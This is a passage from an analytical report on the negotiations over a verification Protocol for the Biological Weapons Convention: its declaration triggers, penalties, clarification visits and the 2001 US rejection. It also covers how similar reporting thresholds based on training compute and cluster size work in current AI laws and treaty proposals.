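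What happened in Iraq after the war is also a reason not to expect too much from visits. UNSCOM, which had far greater powers than the Protocol's inspectors would have had, first visited Al Hakam in autumn 1991, but Iraq did not admit until July 1995 that the plant had made biological agents. By then UNSCOM had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought far more growth medium than its hospitals and laboratories would have needed. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

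The suppliers' records were effective because Iraq did not control them. The composite text had a modest equivalent, under which, according to Pearson and his co-authors, each state would have reported its exports of four kinds of dual-use item every year. These included certain fermenters, according to Brugger. The figures would have been national totals, so they could not have shown which plant received a fermenter, but they might have revealed that a country was importing more equipment than its declared factories could use.

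### What the drug companies objected to

American drug companies accepted parts of the proposed system. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2016; first printed in August 2000) describes where their trade association, PhRMA, agreed with the Federation of American Scientists and where it did not. People from both organisations wrote the article together. Both organisations supported annual declarations, as well as investigations where there was evidence of a violation. They disagreed about routine visits. The scientists considered these essential, while PhRMA thought that their value did not outweigh the risk to trade secrets and to the plants' reputation.

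The concern about secrets was reasonable because a visitor who learned how a company grew a valuable strain could help a competitor. In a 1999 law on US participation in the negotiations, Congress recognised that losing a single strain during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Declarations were less of a problem because they did not ask for recipes or strains, although even a list of products and quantities might interest a rival.

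Reputation was harder to protect with rules. A newspaper might report that weapons inspectors had visited a vaccine company without explaining that a computer had picked its name at random. American companies had in mind the events of early 1994, when Russian officials visited two Pfizer plants under the arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States. One of the plants stood on the site of a wartime weapons plant. A routine programme might have reduced the embarrassment over time, since people would have had less reason to read suspicion into any one visit. The exemption for drug plants worked against this, because any visit to one would then have implied a specific suspicion.

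Cost was the weakest objection to declarations, at least in rich countries, where drug makers already had the required data. Visits would have cost more because companies would have had to prepare staff, cover equipment and keep visitors from contaminating sterile production.

The main response to concerns about confidentiality was managed access, a set of rules that the chemical industry had helped write for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host and the visitors first negotiate what the visitors may see. The host may then withhold a sensitive document or cover a machine, but must make a reasonable effort to answer the visitors' questions another way. Klotz and colleagues wanted American law to let the manager of a private plant, instead of a government official, make these decisions. They also wanted the company to approve its own declaration before the government submitted it.

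The first proposal was sensible, since the manager knows which details are valuable. The second was riskier because the duty to declare would have rested on the United States, so a company that withheld its approval could have put the country in breach. The paper recognised that disagreements might arise and asked for a procedure to settle them in advance.

A commentary printed with the article reported another argument, that plants that met the drug industry's quality rules and received regular inspections were unlikely to present a risk. This is persuasive for a company whose products foreign regulators inspect, but much less so for a state factory whose only inspectors work for the government that might be breaking the treaty.

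### Evidence from trials

Several governments ran practice visits in the 1990s, including a joint trial by Brazil and the United Kingdom in 1996. They generally found that a host could answer the visitors' questions without revealing commercial secrets. This is decent evidence against the industry's main objection, but the hosts had volunteered and were on good terms with the visitors. A trial at a plant that complies with the convention also cannot show whether visitors would notice a violation.

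The 1999 law called for trials at American sites during and after the negotiations. Five years later, the government had still not carried out the thorough assessment the law required, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The institute brought together 14 specialists for the study, with more than 330 years of combined experience in the drug and biotechnology industries. Two of them had also been weapons inspectors in Iraq, and one of those two had inspected Soviet sites as well.

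The group rejected the common claim that the Convention was unverifiable, calling it premature. It proposed five-day inspections that would include a plant tour, a check of the strain collection, a long document review, and staff interviews. Inspectors would have compared the records with one another and assessed whether the plant's work made scientific and financial sense. Companies could have blacked out confidential details irrelevant to compliance. Inspectors would automatically have taken one sample of a finished product.

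This went further than the composite text, which allowed no sampling on routine visits. Industry veterans were therefore willing to accept more than the visits their trade association had opposed. However, they spoke only for themselves, and retired executives have less to lose than a company with a drug in development. The study also contains plans but no results, and it called for trials because neither side had tested its claims.

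The proposed method would have suited Al Hakam, a supposed feed plant with hardly any customers. A violator can prepare one convincing document, but it is harder to make purchase orders, staff records, electricity bills and sales all agree, and Al Hakam would have had trouble accounting for its sales. CSIS cited Iraq and the Soviet Union as proof that states could hide weapons programmes behind commercial work. Those cases are also the best argument for including commercial plants in any visits.

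### What states report on Form G

Form G, a brief voluntary form covering makers of licensed human vaccines, is the surviving equivalent of the vaccine trigger. The published American and British forms list ordinary commercial vaccine plants as well as makers of anthrax vaccine.

These lists show that governments can identify their vaccine plants and that many companies tolerate being named. They are weak evidence that companies would accept visits from inspectors, because a visit is far more intrusive than being named in a government return. The lists also do not give the plants' capacity or containment.

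The form would not have covered either Iraqi plant, because Daura made vaccine for animals and Al Hakam made no vaccine. It also would not cover a plant that supplied only unlicensed vaccines to an army. Adding animal vaccines would be the most valuable change, and veterinary regulators in many countries already have the names of the plants that make them.

### Vaccines that nobody has to grow

Since late 2020 companies have sold vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless part of a virus. Manufacturers make the mRNA with enzymes, usually from a DNA template copied in harmless bacteria, and do not grow the virus. The template and the mRNA may be made at different sites.

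The February 2000 draft could have covered much of this work. It referred to vaccines made in fermenters, in eggs or by "other means", and its definition of a vaccine mentioned nucleic acids, which include mRNA. But the definition also referred to components "obtained from organisms", so a company could have argued that mRNA made with enzymes did not qualify. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's definition of production in August 2000 included synthesis, which would have weakened that argument. Form G avoids the problem because it depends on the licence, not on how the company makes the vaccine.

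It is harder to decide whether an mRNA plant belongs on the list, because it need not handle a pathogen and may have neither strong containment nor large vessels for growing organisms. Other governments would learn less about a capacity for weapons from its declaration than they would have from Daura's. As mRNA methods spread, a trigger that covers every vaccine maker will produce more declarations of little relevance, while one that requires containment or growing equipment will justifiably leave out many new plants.

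Other changes in manufacturing matter more for detection. Many companies now grow cells and microorganisms in disposable plastic bags held in steel frames, and contract manufacturers may switch between customers' products several times a year. An annual form listing last year's products is therefore a poor guide to what such a plant will make next month. The plant's total growing capacity is a better guide, and the 1997 form already included a question about it.

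## Undeclared facilities and the dispute over the whole system

A government could have broken the declaration rules by submitting its declaration late or not at all, accidentally omitting a facility, or deliberately hiding one. Other governments would at first have been unable to tell an accidental omission from a deliberate one. The composite text therefore set penalties for late declarations, some of them automatic, but dealt with missing facilities through questions, meetings and, if enough states agreed, a visit.

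### Late returns

Negotiators added penalties for late returns to the draft in the summer of 1999. Pearson (1999), in *Visits*, thought this reflected experience with the chemical treaty, whose members had been slow to send in their first declarations. The draft listed six penalties, all in brackets. A state that was six months late could have lost:

- its vote in the Conference of States Parties, the meeting of all members;
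- its seat on the Executive Council;
- its right to request a facility investigation or start the procedure for clarifying another state's declaration;
- its right to use the Protocol's general consultation procedures;
- technical help, other than help with preparing declarations;
- access to other states' declarations.

Tóth spread the penalties over two stages, which Pearson and colleagues described.

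| | Initial declaration | Annual declaration | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days after the Protocol took effect for the state | 30 April | None |
| First stage | One year late | Six months late | The state loses access to other states' declarations, and the Executive Council considers up to three more penalties |
| Second stage | Two years late | One year late | Two further penalties apply automatically |

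Pearson and his co-authors named only the loss of access. But the composite text probably kept all six penalties from the 1999 draft, since one, three and two add up to six, and Brugger's other examples, the loss of a Council seat and of a vote, were both in that draft.

These penalties would have worked best on governments that took an active part in the Protocol. A government that wanted to read its neighbours' declarations would have had a good reason to finish its own. A small state with no relevant facilities and no seat on the Council would have had much less to lose, and would most likely have been late because it was short of staff. Practical help would have done more for such a state. The composite text set aside between 6 and 30 visits a year for assistance, including help with declarations.

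A government with a secret weapons programme could have avoided the penalties easily by sending its return on time with one site missing.

### A facility missing from the return

If a state believed that a government had not declared a facility that met a trigger, it could have asked for an explanation, or the head of the Protocol's organisation could have asked the government to declare the site. The government would then have chosen between the Protocol's general consultations and a special clarification procedure. Rissanen reported that some delegates called this choice the "fork in the road".

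The clarification procedure would have been slow. The government would have had 30 days to reply in writing. If its answer did not settle the matter, the two sides would have met. The head of the organisation could then have suggested that the government offer a visit. If it made no offer within 21 days, the case would have gone to the Executive Council, which could have imposed a visit by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. The government would have had seven days' notice of the visit and controlled what the visitors saw. The fixed periods alone add up to 58 days, without the meetings or the time the Council needed to decide.

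This pace was reasonable for an honest mistake. A ministry that had overlooked a university laboratory could have apologised and enclosed the missing form in its first letter, without being accused of making weapons. But 58 days would also have given a violator time to empty a small laboratory and prepare a cover story for a large plant.

A state with evidence of weapons work could have requested a facility investigation instead. The government of the state under investigation would have had as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrived in the country, and would have had to admit up to 25 investigators to the site within 108 hours of that notice. It could still have refused to let them take samples. Although an investigation was the more serious step, it needed fewer votes than a clarification visit. If all 51 Council members had voted, 26 could have approved an investigation, but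 it would have taken 34 to impose a visit. One reason may be that a state requesting an investigation had to support its request with specific information and risked losing rights if the Council decided that it had abused the procedure.

Delegations disagreed about whether undeclared facilities needed a special procedure. In September 1999 a group of mainly non-aligned states proposed to handle them only through general consultations, while the European Union wanted mandatory visits to cover them. After consultations in May 2001, Tóth reported that one side still thought the clarification procedure "superfluous", while the other called it, and mandatory visits in particular, "the single most important activity in the Protocol".

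### What an omission would have proved

Defenders of the Protocol argued that the duty to declare would make a secret weapons laboratory harder to run, even though they never expected a violator to declare one. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, who thought that a government would ideally hide a weapons programme in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If the plant had to be declared and might be visited, the government would not risk using it and would have to work at a secret site. Any sign of suspicious activity there could lead to closer surveillance, requests for clarification or an investigation.

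On this argument, an undeclared site that met a trigger would by itself show that the government had broken the Protocol's reporting rule. It would also be evidence of a weapons programme, but the strength of that evidence would depend on how often honest governments failed to declare such sites by mistake.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that one in every 1,000 sites that meet a trigger is used for secret weapons work, that a violator always omits such a site from its declaration, and that honest governments accidentally omit one site in 20. Out of 1,000 sites, about 51 would be undeclared, and the chance that any one of them was a weapons site would be about 2 per cent. If clearer triggers reduced honest mistakes to one in 200, only about six sites would be undeclared, and the chance would rise to about 17 per cent.

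An omission would therefore have been a good reason to ask questions but poor proof of a violation, and vague triggers would have made it even weaker evidence. Rosenberg likewise wrote that the Protocol was meant to raise or remove suspicions so that governments could direct their own intelligence services at the right places, and was "not designed to find the smoking gun". She thought that a challenge over the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk would have forced the Soviet Union to bar inspectors openly, which might have restrained the later growth of its programme. That restraining effect is speculative, since the Soviet leadership put up with a great deal of suspicion after the outbreak without stopping the programme.

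### Who would have carried the burden

Developed and developing states disagreed about visits as well as forms. Brugger reported that some states wanted to spread random visits equally among countries, others wanted to allocate them by the number of facilities each country declared, and others wanted to limit them to certain types of facility. The non-aligned proposal of 1999 included a bracketed option to limit random visits to defence facilities and maximum-containment (BL-4) laboratories. Most developing countries had neither, so nearly all the visits would have gone to richer states.

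Pearson objected that governments would take less care over declarations for any type of facility that inspectors never visited. He also pointed out that many developing states wanted the option of asking a visiting team to stay on for a few days to give technical help, and would lose it.

Non-aligned states expected to receive more clarification visits than Western countries would, so they opposed mandatory visits and visits to undeclared sites. Each side was most willing to accept the kind of visit that it expected the other to receive. Developed states, with their large industries, would have filled in most of the declaration forms and received most of the random visits, while developing states feared that they would be the main suspects.

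Tóth's compromise made the chance of a random visit proportional to the number of facilities a state declared, with a minimum of two visits in five years for any state that declared facilities and a maximum of seven a year. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared facilities worldwide. With 90 random visits a year, an average facility would have received one about every 28 years. A state with 200 facilities would have received about seven visits a year. A state with a single facility would have received two in five years, making that facility about 11 times as likely as the average one to be visited in any given year. States with the fewest declared facilities would therefore have had the heaviest burden per facility, though states with many would have had more work in total.

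When delegations first discussed the composite text in April 2001, China listed declaration triggers among the major issues that Tóth had not "properly" addressed, along with clarification visits, decisions on investigations, and transfers of biological materials and equipment. It called the text "discriminatory" and "far from the final agreement". China also favoured the 1925 start date for past weapons programmes, which would have covered Japan's programme.

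China, Cuba and Pakistan wanted to keep negotiating from the rolling text, which still had about 1,400 brackets. But by the end of that session, some forty countries had expressed support for Tóth's text. The two sides disagreed seriously over triggers, but more deeply over transfers and export controls. Several developing states saw the Australia Group's export controls as a barrier to their economic development and wanted the Protocol to replace them with common rules.

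### The American rejection

The United States said almost nothing during the April session because the new Bush administration was reviewing its policy. *Disarmament Diplomacy* traced the first report of a likely rejection to late April, and on 20 May *The New York Times* reported that the review would recommend against the text. According to Rosenberg, the review found 38 substantive problems, but the government did not publish the details.

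The Ad Hoc Group met again on 23 July. Over the first two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported the composite text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July the American delegation said in a ten-page statement that it could not support the text "even with changes". Further drafting could not meet this objection, because the Americans were rejecting the whole approach.

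Critics of the Protocol argued that relevant facilities were too numerous and too similar for a list of them to be useful, and that a violator could work in places that nobody had to declare. They also argued that declarations and visits would endanger defence and business secrets. They concluded that the Protocol would add too little to the world's ability to detect violations to justify its risks.

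### Too many facilities, too much alike

The United States estimated that it alone had "thousands, if not the tens of thousands" of facilities potentially relevant to the Convention. It saw no hope of making a complete and accurate inventory of them, or of keeping one up to date.

Pearson and his co-authors replied that the triggers were never meant to produce such an inventory, and cited the national surveys, which had found only tens of declarable facilities in a country. They added that the chemical treaty, which the Americans held up as a contrast, does not cover every relevant plant either. It exempts a plant that could make a listed chemical but does not, even if that plant is identical to one that a state must declare.

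This reply refutes the claim that the task was impossible. The American figure covered every facility that might matter, while the survey figures covered only those that met a set of declaration triggers. Neither side had published a count of the American facilities that the composite text would have covered.

The reply is weaker on whether the right facilities were selected. The Americans complained that most inspections would take place in the countries "least likely to be proliferation candidates". Pearson and his co-authors answered that no treaty could sort its members into suspects and innocents, and that every state had to accept the same rules. That is true, and few states would have signed a treaty that named them as suspects. This explains why inspectors would have had to visit so many innocent facilities, but it does not show that the visits would have caught any violators.

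Rosenberg thought the American complaint about gaps was insincere, because the United States had helped to create them. It had narrowed the defence trigger and, in 2001, decided to oppose declarations from production facilities other than vaccine plants. This criticism of American policy is fair, but it does not help the Protocol much, since a violator could have used a gap no matter which country had asked for it.

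### Where a violator would go

In its statement, the United States argued that the exemptions for smaller defence facilities would let a violator hide significant work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". A government that kept each weapons laboratory below the size limits, or outside the listed activities, would have had nothing to declare, so there would have been no omission to discover. This is a better argument than the common version of the second premise, which is that a violator will simply lie.

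The defenders' main argument does not answer this, because an undeclared site counts as evidence only if it met a trigger. Several of the test cases in the sections on individual triggers would have met no civilian triggers, or only doubtful ones. The defenders could still say that a government would have had to split its programme into small units, avoid certain equipment and give up its best commercial cover. These restrictions would have hindered a large military programme considerably, but a small one very little.

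The United States also argued that random visits would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a site involved in violations. Pearson and his co-authors answered that a government could never be sure of this, because visitors might notice something that did not fit the declaration. Rosenberg cited the UN inspectors in Iraq, who quickly spotted such inconsistencies even when they could not yet prove a violation. Their record shows that specialists can notice inconsistencies once inside a site, but not how much they would have seen if the host had fully controlled their access.

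Pearson and his co-authors also helped the other side's case by writing that a state considering a weapons programme would be unlikely to join the Protocol, because it might be exposed. If so, the declarations would have come mostly from states with nothing to hide. Staying out might have attracted attention, but many innocent states would probably have stayed out too, at least for the first few years.

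### Defence and business secrets

The United States said that if states had to declare all their defence work, the risk to national security would become "truly unbearable". It also said random visits could harm innocent facilities by exposing commercial secrets.

Besides the host's control over visits, the defenders had other answers to concerns about business secrets. Pearson and his co-authors calculated that American industry would have received perhaps four visits a year, of at most two days each, while the US Food and Drug Administration was already making about 22,000 inspections a year. Rosenberg added that European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals, had cooperated with governments that supported the Protocol. For companies still worried, she recommended writing further safeguards into American law, as Klotz, Marie Chevrier and their colleagues had proposed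 together with the drug industry.

They could also quote the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, who told a congressional subcommittee in September 2000 that inspections under the chemical treaty had not exposed sensitive information at American military or commercial sites. He was confident that the government could protect such information equally well at biological sites by the time any Protocol took effect. Ten months later the United States called the safeguards insufficient, without explaining what had changed.

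Defence secrets were harder to protect. Pearson and his co-authors noted that the forms did not require states to reveal weaknesses in their defences, and that Spain and Australia had each held a practice visit at a defence facility in 2000. Other countries with defence programmes had also accepted the rules. But controlling visits would not have protected a project whose existence was secret, such as Clear Vision or Bacchus, because the state would have had to mention the work in its declaration, at least in general terms.

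### Verification and transparency

The last premise depends on what the Protocol was for. Rosenberg explained that American officials called a treaty verifiable only if they could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a military threat to the United States. The Protocol would clearly have failed that standard, and its defenders said so. James Leonard, who supported the text, wrote in *An Essential First Step* that verification is very difficult in the biological field.

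The United States had not always applied this standard. At the 1994 special conference, Mahley had asked for mandatory declarations to serve as "an official benchmark for identifying discrepancies or ambiguities". In July 1998 the United States joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. Mahley testified in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the Protocol to make the Convention effectively verifiable, but that greater openness could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat".

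Pearson and his co-authors argued that the Ad Hoc Group's mandate referred only to strengthening the Convention, not to uncovering illicit activity. This is correct but rather legalistic, since a ban is hardly stronger if it remains just as easy to violate. They accepted that deterrence was one of the aims, and rated mandatory declarations "moderate" as a deterrent, random visits and clarification procedures "good", and investigations "high". These ratings were their own judgements, and no data existed to test them.

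The better argument for the Protocol was that the Americans had compared it with a system that would reliably catch violators, when the actual alternative was the Convention alone, which had neither mandatory declarations nor any routine way to follow up a doubtful declaration. John Gee, then deputy head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, said in 1999 that declarations under the chemical treaty had answered many questions on which governments had previously had only press reports and intelligence estimates. This is evidence that declarations can correct false suspicions, which is a benefit even if they never expose a violator.

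On the American premises, therefore, the Protocol could not have guaranteed detection but might still have had some value. To justify rejecting it on these grounds, the United States also had to show that the risks outweighed the modest benefits, and that argument depended mainly on the defence secrets it could not discuss in public.

### Critics outside the government

Others shared the Bush administration's doubts about the protocol. Alan Zelicoff, who had surveyed the Department of Energy's laboratories in 1996, criticized it in *An Impractical Protocol*. Other critics feared that years of compromise had left the measures so weak that they would do more harm than good, by falsely reassuring the world that the problem was being dealt with.

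Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther, in their commentary for the Arms Control Association, expected declarations to set standards of good practice and reduce misunderstandings, but not to give robust protection against a deliberate violation. They also feared that declarations might create suspicion between states that obeyed the Convention but distrusted each other. They called it "an uncomfortably close question" whether the text would do more good than harm, but gave the text the benefit of the doubt.

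The worry about suspicion is plausible. A government that already distrusts its neighbour may take a declaration of defence work as an admission of wrongdoing, or assume that a careless omission was deliberate. But such a government would have been suspicious without a declaration too, and the clarification procedure would at least have given it a way to ask questions. False reassurance seems the more serious danger, and it would have depended on whether officials understood that they could learn little about undeclared sites from a complete set of forms.

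Some outside critics thought the text was weak because the United States had never tried out its inspection procedures. Rosenberg replied that other countries had reported 12 trial visits, all with favourable results, half of them involving more than one country or foreign observers. She agreed that American trials might reassure the companies affected. Such trials might also have settled some of the argument over burden by producing the American figures that both sides lacked.

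### Nearly forty years without an obligation

The confidence-building measures (CBMs) show how much states report without a legal duty. Lentzos (2023), in *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime*, distinguishes the legally binding layer of the Convention's compliance system from the political layer, which includes the CBMs.

Participation has improved only slowly since the 1990s. More than 90 of the Convention's nearly 190 members still send nothing in a typical year. Many of them probably have little to report, but other governments cannot be sure which ones.

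A return can also contain very little. The United Nations provides a one-page form with nine rows, one for each measure or part of a measure. In each row, a government may tick "nothing to declare", or tick "nothing new to declare" and give the year of its last full answer. This is sensible for subjects that seldom change, such as past programmes, but it also allows a government to complete the whole exchange with nine ticks. A reader who wants the facts behind a "nothing new" must find the earlier return and trust that the government has checked for changes.

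Public access is also uneven, because each government decides whether to publish its return or restrict it to other members. When a return is published, academics and journalists can compare it with scientific papers, company reports and building plans, and may notice a laboratory missing from it that foreign ministries did not have time to look for. The Protocol would not necessarily have solved this problem, because it gave only member states the right to see declarations.

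The chemical treaty's record suggests that a legal duty to declare might not have produced nearly complete reporting. Twenty months after that treaty took effect, more than a quarter of its members had not submitted their compulsory first declarations. That was still better than the CBMs have achieved after nearly forty years, and the treaty had an organisation with its own staff that could pursue the governments that were late.

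*Memorandum submitted by Professor Dando and Professor Pearson* reached a similar view. Based on the record of the CBMs, it rated the reliability of declarations as poor in isolation, but judged that follow-up procedures and measures to ensure submission could raise it to good. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, a network of European research institutes, lists mandatory CBMs among the proposals for strengthening the Convention, and attributes the idea to people who think the voluntary version is ineffective. A legal duty alone would probably increase the number of returns without making them more accurate.

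### The Working Group since 2023

In December 2001, at the end of the Convention's Fifth Review Conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year to avoid a complete breakdown. For most of the next two decades, they held annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and disease surveillance but did not negotiate on verification.

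The Ninth Review Conference reopened the subject in December 2022 by creating a working group on strengthening the Convention, which began meeting in 2023. The group's mandate has seven parts, including one on "compliance and verification" and another on confidence-building and transparency. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the conference's statement that the new group does not "supersede, supplant or change" the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The 1994 mandate therefore still formally exists. States that want a binding protocol can continue to appeal to it, but states that oppose one have not had to agree to revive it.

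The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. Its chair circulated the draft report that October, but the session two months later ended without agreement on a final version. Dando and Whitby had written at the start of the year that rapid strengthening of the convention seemed unlikely. They expected any effective system to need declarations, visits and inspections eventually, like those of the chemical treaty. The United States had rejected much the same combination in 2001.

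Stated American policy has also shifted. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what information the system would use or whether states would have to supply it. An AI system could compare declarations with trade records and scientific papers far faster than the staff proposed in 2001 could, but it would still need a rule for which facilities governments had to declare.

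The Working Group's talks continued into 2026, with another session planned for December. By 5 December the parties had not agreed on any new declaration rule or verification system. Their next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

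## Declaration thresholds for AI computing and biology facilities

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI face a version of the Ad Hoc Group's problem. If companies or states must report only some AI facilities, someone has to decide what makes a facility reportable. Since 2023, most laws and treaty drafts have used a numerical threshold, based on either the amount of computation used to train a model or the number of chips in one place.

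*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses the Convention as a case study with lessons for AI, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Convention lacks formal verification and that states have broken it. Applying the Protocol negotiators' tests for triggers to computing goes further than these comparisons and is an inference.

### Models, developers, data centres and laboratories

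Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵. A computing cluster is a group of chips linked to work on the same task. Analysts often measure its speed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and can predict their properties or design new ones.

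A trigger can apply to a model, the company that develops it, the data centre that houses the chips, or a laboratory that could make what a model designs. The choice determines who has to report and what they know. A company that trains a model on rented chips knows what the model is for, while the data centre's owner knows how many chips ran and for how long.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's current law and New York's put duties only on developers, whereas an earlier Californian bill would also have covered compute providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its wider coverage would have been useful because a data centre's records might reveal that a developer had understated the size of a training run. Foreign suppliers' records were useful in Iraq for the same reason.

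### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. These rules have applied since August 2025. A 2026 amendment postponed the deadlines for a separate category, high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

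California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a large model that can serve many purposes) with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, so the stricter tier has a combined trigger of compute and revenue. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes these conditions. Developers publish safety information and report serious incidents, so the law is partly a declaration system, but it does not create a register of facilities.

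New York and Illinois have passed similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The coverage of California's law could still change, since the choice of companies is among the decisions the state faces in carrying it out (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, that would remove the threshold and bring back the long lists that Pearson warned about. The federal government may also resist, since a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

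President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report computing clusters if the machines were in one data centre, had fast links between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

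The most detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has much lower thresholds. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to report those above 10²². States would also have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. No government has adopted the proposal, and according to the paper, the political will for it does not yet exist.

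| Rule | Attaches to | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | Model | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | Revoked |
| US executive order of 2023 | Cluster | 10²⁰ operations a second | Revoked |
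| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Training run | Report above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Proposal |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |

### How many models there are above each line

The Ad Hoc Group wanted triggers that caught relevant sites, produced a manageable number of declarations and would be interpreted the same way by different officials. For AI models, the nearest counterpart to the national surveys is the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. By about mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from only 12 developers, that it thought had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It found another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might have been above it.

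In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how these numbers would grow. They projected that the total computation available for AI would increase about fourfold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. They divided this training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when most training computation went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, all the actual counts fell within its 90 per cent ranges.

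The table combines Epoch AI's counts with these forecasts, which give a median and a 90 per cent range in brackets. The first four rows are running totals, and the last row counts only models released in that year.

| Training compute | Known in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²³ FLOP | At least 324 | – | – |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, and 22 doubtful | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
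| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | None | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | – | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Even the highest of these worldwide figures is less than half the number of sites in Canada alone that worked with listed agents. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable, publicly known models, so they miss secret models and many smaller ones.

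Kumar and Manning worry that this growth could strain regulators. The strain would depend mostly on what regulators have to do after a declaration. An office could easily keep a register of 300 models with a short form for each, but testing all of them would take a large specialist staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention's short forms for ordinary chemical plants are a precedent for such a register.

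The count also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that counted every version would produce a longer list.

A developer can apply a compute threshold to its own model fairly reliably because it knows which chips it used and for how long. Other governments would find the result harder to check. Epoch AI rated its estimates as highly precise for only nine of the 33 models and gave no figure for eight. Its estimates based on test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated the compute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so an outsider could not have told whether the model exceeded California's threshold.

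The threshold in the last row of the table moves with the amount of compute used for the largest model. This would keep the yearly number of declarations steady, but a developer would need to know how much compute its biggest rival had used, which may be secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a fixed number every few months. The regulator would still need reliable information about the largest model, even if that model is unreleased.

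### Counting clusters

Large AI data centres are easy to count, and Epoch AI covers 99 of the world's largest using satellite images, building permits and other records. The biggest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. That is nearly 15 times the threshold in the 2023 order if an H100's speed is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, but the order did not specify a number format. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast, half as many chips would have met the threshold, so officials in two agencies could have disagreed about whether the same data centre met it.

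The order's model and cluster thresholds did not match well either. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer trains with 8-bit arithmetic and gets half of each chip's top speed. On those assumptions, about 13,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A cluster of that size would have been far below the cluster reporting threshold, so the government would have learned of the training run only from the developer.

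A much lower cluster threshold would close this gap but make the count uncertain. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because so few would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. A set of 16 H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own one.

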